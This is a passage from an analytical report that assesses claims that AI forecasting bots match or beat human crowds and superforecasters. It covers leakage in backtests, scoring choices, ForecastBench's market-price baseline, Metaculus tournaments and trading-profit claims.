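Accuracy is also not a proper score. Phan and colleagues' announcement didn't define accuracy, which usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. One reader of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement posted on the discussion site LessWrong, guessed that accuracy meant the average probability given to the actual outcome, which would reward exaggerated forecasts.

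The technical report also included Brier scores of 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd, so the bot did worse. It beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

#### The disputed cutoff

Phan and colleagues stated that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Halawi responded on social media that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson became speaker at the end of October 2023, and the change was the subject of a Metaculus question. This one example suggests that the cutoff was not exact, but it doesn't show how many of the 177 answers might have been in the training data.

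GPT-4o's release date doesn't rule out leakage either. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, after the deadline for the announcement's example, the question of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024.

#### Leaks through search

A LessWrong reader tested the search method on the same example by searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024. The bot's code read publication dates from tags in the page, and those tags also gave 2022.

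After a reply from a user called AdamK, apparently Adam Khoja, one of the bot's developers, the reader checked the code again and found that it also looked for tags showing when a page was last updated. The reader doubted that these tags were reliable. Paleka and colleagues add that the bot discarded articles that obviously contained later information. The bot therefore had more protection against leaks than its first critics assumed, and nobody showed how many of its forecasts had benefited from one.

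#### The retest

The retest gives much stronger evidence against the claim. Halawi ran the bot's published code, with the same models, prompts and search, on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, where lower is better. The bot's score was about midway between the crowd's and the score from always answering 50%.

That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two scores typically differed by 0.2 on a single question, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.011, a fifth of the gap. The new questions were harder for the crowd too, but the bot's score worsened by about 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for the crowd. The bot lost the retest even though any leaks through its search could still have helped it.

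Halawi, who had built a rival forecasting system, reported the retest in a social media thread, not a paper. One reader reasonably wanted somebody else to repeat the test before trusting it. But only a serious mistake in the retest would explain a gap this large.

#### The developers' defense

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve, and that its probabilities were not always consistent. They defended the word "superhuman" by comparing the bot to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on a particular benchmark even though some altered images cause errors.

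Readers soon found errors in the bot's forecasts. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. It also gave a 15% chance that two California teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals. That was practically impossible, because all the California teams play in the Western Conference and the finals are between the Western and Eastern Conference winners.

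Such errors don't prove that the bot's average score was bad, but they make it harder to believe that the bot matched a good crowd. A Metaculus representative invited the developers to enter the bot in the platform's live tournament and offered to pay for its model calls. A live score would have been more informative than further arguments about the backtest.

### What FutureSearch found and what it corrected

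FutureSearch reviewed the three papers and a fourth, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) by Hsieh, Fu and Chen. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest: if simple prompts could produce superhuman forecasts, much of its own work would be obsolete. It proposed calling an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd on enough randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. One reader objected that this bar was too high because the crowd outperforms nearly every individual. FutureSearch replied that the papers used the crowd as their benchmark.

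FutureSearch criticized Hsieh and colleagues' paper more harshly than any other except Phan and colleagues'. Hsieh and colleagues had collected Manifold questions on April 15, 2024, and kept those that resolved within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that many of these had attracted few traders. The paper also compared Manifold's forecasts from that day with model forecasts made at an unspecified later date, relying on Google's date filter to hide later events from the models. In a sample of its reasoning, the paper's agent invented base rates and simulations because its searches had found no relevant data.

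FutureSearch called the work of Halawi and colleagues "by far the best" of the four, but objected that its title and conclusions made a gap of 0.03 sound like near parity. Besides the small sample, its main complaint about the work of Schoenegger and colleagues was that nine of the 12 models couldn't search the web.

FutureSearch also corrected two errors in its own post. It had wrongly claimed that Phan and colleagues compared their bot with the average of five random users instead of the Metaculus crowd. It had also implied that the combined forecast of Schoenegger and colleagues could never use recent information, although three of the models had web access. Neither correction affects its main criticisms. FutureSearch concluded that AI could already outperform average or even experienced human forecasters, but that no autonomous system was likely to be close to the crowd or the top 2%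 of Metaculus users.

### The same faults in a later study

The same few faults recur across these papers.

| Fault | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Weak human crowd | Short-lived Manifold questions in Hsieh and colleagues' paper | Questions with many active forecasters |
| Accuracy instead of a proper score | The headline result of Phan and colleagues | The Brier or log score |
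| Too few questions | 31 in Schoenegger and colleagues' test | Several hundred questions |
| Unequal information | Human forecasts from April 15, model forecasts from later | The same forecast date for both, or a live test |
| A correction applied to one side | Platt scaling in Phan and colleagues' report | The same correction for the crowd |

The result can depend largely on which crowd a system is compared with. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd by 0.045 on Polymarket and 0.030 on Metaculus, but by only 0.019 on Manifold, so it would look much closer to human level if tested only on Manifold.

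Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, avoided some of these faults. Lu tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score on the main set of 334 questions, at 0.135. Lu concluded that models had surpassed the human crowd but were still far behind experts, though neither conclusion follows from the numbers.

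The crowd's score of 0.149 came from Halawi and colleagues' study, which used different questions. Lu notes that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, but compares them anyway. The 0.149 covers questions from five platforms. On Metaculus questions alone, the crowd in that study scored 0.104, which would put o3 well behind. That comparison would be just as invalid, but it shows that the result depends on which crowd score is used.

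The comparison with experts sets a median against a mean. Metaculus had paid ten strong forecasters to answer 157 of the main questions, and Lu gives their score as 0.0225. That is the median of their scores on individual questions, while o3's 0.135 is a mean. For example, someone who always says 85%, and is right 85% of the time, gets 0.0225 on most questions and 0.7225 on the rest, so their median is 0.0225 but their mean is 0.1275.

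The experts' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. Of the other 130 questions, experts answered 41, with a mean of 0.122. That was slightly better than the 0.131 of o3-pro, the best model on that set. Both differences are within the margin of error, and the experts answered only some of the questions that the models did, so the study doesn't establish whether the experts or the models forecast better.

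Lu took a useful precaution against leaks through search. Lu saved news articles for the 130 questions on the day each one opened, and collected articles for the main set afterwards with a date filter. o3 scored 0.138 on the 130 questions and 0.135 on the main set, so there is no sign of a large leak. This check can't rule out leaks in the weights, which are possible because o3 came out in April 2025, after the period the questions covered, and Lu relied on its stated cutoff of May 2024.

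### Refuted or unproven

Unless Halawi's retest was badly flawed, the claim that FiveThirtyNine matched the Metaculus crowd is wrong. The claim that the bot was superhuman relied on that match, so it fails too. Leakage may explain the original result, but nobody has shown that it does.

The other claims remain unproven. Schoenegger and colleagues showed that their combined models did better than always answering 50%, but not that they matched the crowd. Hsieh and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish skill from the effects of a weak crowd and later information. Halawi and colleagues' system clearly trailed the crowd overall, and its small advantage on selected questions could be due to chance.

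The 2024 papers and Lu's study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Douven compared newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, only with Manifold prices. None of these results shows whether 2026 systems can match the best human forecasters.

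## How do AI forecasters fare in live tests against top humans and markets?

Live tests avoid leakage, and two organizations run them with top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots compete with its professional forecasters, called Pros. In 2026, both found the best AI systems and the best human forecasters too close in performance to tell apart.

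### How ForecastBench works

A round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. A forecaster gives one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, one for each resolution date.

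The prompt for a market question includes the market price from the day the institute built the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw these prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Today's systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in July 2024, so ForecastBench subtracts a measure of question difficulty from each Brier score. For a market question, that measure is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative adjusted score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

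Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. A system from 2026 never answered the superforecasters' questions, so comparing it with them depends on other models that answered questions in several rounds and so link the old questions to the new ones.

ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index and averages the results for market and dataset questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset questions. Because the two sets have equal weight, luck on a few market questions can noticeably change the superforecasters' overall score.

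### The finding of July 2026

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still ranked superforecasters ahead of every model, with GPT-4.5 the closest. When the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index in March 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 70.6 to 67.9, according to Kučinskas and colleagues. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May.

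In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many of them concern one-off events, while doing well on dataset questions depends on looking up a lot of numbers.

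The institute tested how easily chance could explain the differences in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system.

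None of these values proves that a system is as good as the superforecasters, because a test with few questions also gives high p-values. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance. It expects the rankings to shift as more questions resolve, and repeats that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts weakens over time.

By the autumn, the best AI system had almost caught up with the typical superforecaster, scoring 68.8 against 68.9, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would also score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are still far from perfect.

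The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison between today's systems and humans forecasting in the same period. Harford said those forecasts were still being collected, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It argues that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. It also repeats its objection that the human forecasters worked mostly alone, citing randomized experiments in which teams beat individuals, and adds that they hardly updated their forecasts.

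Given these facts, the July result shows only that AI systems match the median of individual superforecasters who each answered once. A team that worked on the same questions for weeks would probably score higher, though nobody has measured the difference on ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects the new round to restart the comparison without fixing this problem, and would prefer a contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by decision makers.

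It also doubts that the market questions test judgment about unusual events. For example, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as a market question, but a sports database settles it. The strongest objection is that the leading systems may be copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and the July post did not discuss whether the leading systems were doing the same.

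### The score for repeating the price

Dominus calculated how well a forecaster can score on market questions by repeating the price. On August 11, 2026, the market part of the Brier Index was

(1 − √(adjusted score + 0.0769)) × 100

where 0.0769 is the average difficulty of the market questions. A forecaster who always gave the price on the due date would have an adjusted score of 0 and an index of 72.3. Nobody had that price when the institute built the questions, and the price in the prompt, ten days older, was slightly less accurate. Repeating it would give an adjusted score of 0.0076 and an index of 70.9. Dominus calls this the copier line, because a forecaster at that level has added nothing to the information in the prompt.

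| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt (the copier line) | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The institute runs its own models with and without the market price. Without it, they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Adding the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below what copying the price would have earned.

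Dominus then tested which of 527 entries differed significantly from the market. With so many tests, some entries will look better than the market by luck, because a forecaster with no edge has a 2.5% chance of getting a 95% interval that lies entirely on the winning side. Excluding the entries that clearly lost to the market, 90 might have had no real edge or deficit, and about two of those would be expected to look like winners by luck. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

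To allow for this, Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the fresher price from the due date. A system that exactly copied the price in its prompt would lose to the fresher price by 0.0076 on average, so it could be among the 442. Comparing the entries with the copier line is fairer to them, and three quarters of those on the public leaderboard still did not beat it.

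Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. Uncorrected, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before any scores existed. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi's system in July for ranking first. The system's July and August scores cover many of the same questions, so some of the luck that helped it rank first would still affect the August test.

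### Parity without an edge over the market

The July finding and the copier line are compatible, even though superforecasters are supposed to beat markets, because one test compares two forecasters with each other while the other compares them with the market price.

| | Lead over the market's Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

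Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012 judging from the intervals, so the two could easily be equally good. Each leads the market by two to two and a half standard errors, which would be decent evidence in a single planned test but isn't enough for the best of 527 entries. Matching the superforecasters doesn't prove that a system beats the market, because the superforecasters have not firmly established an edge over the market on these 57 questions. Both may well have a real edge that would show up with more questions.

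Results also depend on the mix of questions. On about half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on it. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is unsure. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from getting more questions where the market was unsure, but adjusting for this only changed their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

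Index scores are also comparable only when taken on the same day, because the index drifts as questions resolve. In April, Good Judgment cited a score of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was unchanged. Harder questions had resolved, which raised the average difficulty in the formula by 37% and lowered everyone's index.

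Many entries' forecasts are close to market prices. One anonymous system in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. The system could have copied the prices, or its own research could have reached the same answer on questions whose outcome was nearly certain. Dominus cautions that this resemblance doesn't show how a system made its forecasts.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. According to Good Judgment, the AI did no better and no worse than the market, and its explanations described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored best. But the comparison was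 a backtest covering only about a dozen decisions, since the Fed schedules eight a year. One correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of skill, because an overconfident forecaster would also have given it.

### Six seasons against the Pros

Two of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to Metaculus's tournaments, because the human forecasts are new each season and the humans work together. In spring 2026, ten Pros, chosen for their record on the platform, answered 99 questions that Metaculus picked at random from the bots' questions. They had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

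Metaculus then compared the Pros' team with a team of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. The score again uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities, so zero means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
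| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.94) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. Wilson, who published the summer results on December 1, 2026, reports that the further change from spring to summer was too small to be significant.

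The interval for spring 2026 is also much narrower than the one a year earlier, although the number of questions barely changed. The typical difference between the teams on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18. The bots' forecasts on individual questions had therefore moved closer to the Pros', and the near-tie is not just the result of large wins and losses cancelling out.

The Pros still had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Slightly bolder forecasts by the Pros would explain this pattern. For example, if the Pros forecast 95% and the bots 90%, the Pros gain 5 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't.

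The bots' results also varied by question type. In spring they trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric questions. Metaculus advises against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because there were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

Metaculus found that some bot makers raised their scores on numeric questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be one, such as a count of aircraft deliveries. A bot can submit such a spiky distribution through software, but a person would have to draw it by hand. When Metaculus finds these questions, it now converts them to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

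Pros still did better than bots when ranked individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. A single bot is less accurate than a team of ten bots, so the team's accuracy overstates what a user can expect from one system.

Better models and better software around them both seem to have helped the bots. Metaculus runs its own bots, which use the same simple prompt with different models. The best of these ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, because other makers' more elaborate systems had overtaken Metaculus's bots. Among the outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten highest scorers all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

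These tournaments cover events that resolve within a few months. They give little evidence about forecasts for 2030, or about questions that nobody can write precise resolution criteria for.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots on one leaderboard. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

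One of Metaculus's simple bots, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it scored below most of the regular participants.

Metaculus users gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On August 20, with the season still running, the bot laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed position partly because of these results. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes the Cups as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

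Repeated strong results are better evidence of skill than one season's ranking. Partway through the summer Cup, two people and two bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while another strong bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th. The fall Cup has no final result yet because it ends on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

In November, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, stated that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, citing the institute's July post and an *Economist* article about the Metaculus Cup. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, at least on short-term questions, but much weaker evidence that they beat them. The institute reported parity, and the Pros came out slightly ahead again in the summer results published two weeks later.

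The next few seasons will also test a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discussed in Astral Codex Ten, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters at geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple software. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance that no forecaster can remove. If AI scores level off near the Pros' scores, that would support the prediction, while a clear, lasting AI lead would refute it. The 2026 results are compatible with either outcome.

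### What trading profits show

Some makers of AI forecasters cite their financial returns. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Preseen's founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. He believes both claims but concludes that the best bots and the best people are too close in skill to rank, though bots may be slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

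A trader can make large profits without being more accurate than the market overall, because traders can skip every market where the price looks right. A forecaster on ForecastBench, by contrast, has to answer all the questions. The small model trained by Turtel and colleagues made a simulated profit although it was less accurate than the market.

A trader who reinvests the winnings doesn't need a large edge to make a large profit. Suppose a bot buys 50-cent contracts that pay a dollar 55% of the time. If it stakes a tenth of its money on each, the money grows by about 0.5% per bet on average. Turning $35 into $2 million would take about 2,200 bets one after another, or ten a day for seven months, before fees. A person would struggle to find and place that many, but a program that scans hundreds of markets a week might manage it.

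Preseen's founder told Alexander that another seven months wouldn't bring a similar gain, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and similar systems had begun competing for the rest. That suggests the profits came from neglected markets, where prices are less accurate, rather than from outguessing busy markets on major events.

Success stories told at conferences are also a biased sample, because people whose bots lost their $35 usually don't present them. If many people try, a few will have spectacular results even when nobody has much skill. A complete list of trades, including those from failed accounts and the prices at the time, would separate skill from luck far better than a final balance.

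Trading is useful as a test because the future can't leak into a bet on an open market. Competitions keep a public record of losers as well as winners. Preseen's bot came first in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament, ahead of all the human competitors. This supports the idea that AI systems are strongest in finance, but it is only one tournament.

### Which of these systems learned from outcomes?

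The makers of the leading systems disclose little about training. The systems that have been described are mostly commercial language models with elaborate methods added for searching for information and combining forecasts.

| System | Live result | What its maker discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | First on ForecastBench in July 2026 | Several models combined, with search and a final review |
| GreeneiBot2 | First in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament | Commercial models, several search services, repeated runs |
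| Torchcast | Top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026 | Its own trained models together with commercial ones |
| manticAI | Fourth in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament | Its maker, Mantic, has trained gpt-oss-120b on outcomes |

Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that it trains some of its models, but the institute's post doesn't describe the training method, so it's unclear whether they learned from resolved questions. The preliminary leaderboard also covers only dataset questions, the half on which 17 submissions already ranked above the superforecasters. In Mantic's published experiment, its trained model improved a combination of forecasts, but the tournament bot may not have used that model.

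Foresight-v3 is the clearest candidate for a model that has come close to superforecasters in a live test. It was made by Lightning Rod, the company behind the studies by Turtel and colleagues on training models on outcomes. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that in July the model was inside the superforecasters' confidence interval on ForecastBench. The interval is wide, so this is an easy standard to meet, and the report comes from the model's maker.

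FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) attributes the company's live rankings mostly to work on a benchmark of resolved questions. Partway through the summer, its agent ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus's tournament and was ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. The company could compare versions of the agent by backtest within days, then check the results in live tournaments. A backtest that rewarded only the use of leaked information would have been unlikely to produce a bot that led a live tournament, although a bot in first place mid-season has probably also been lucky.
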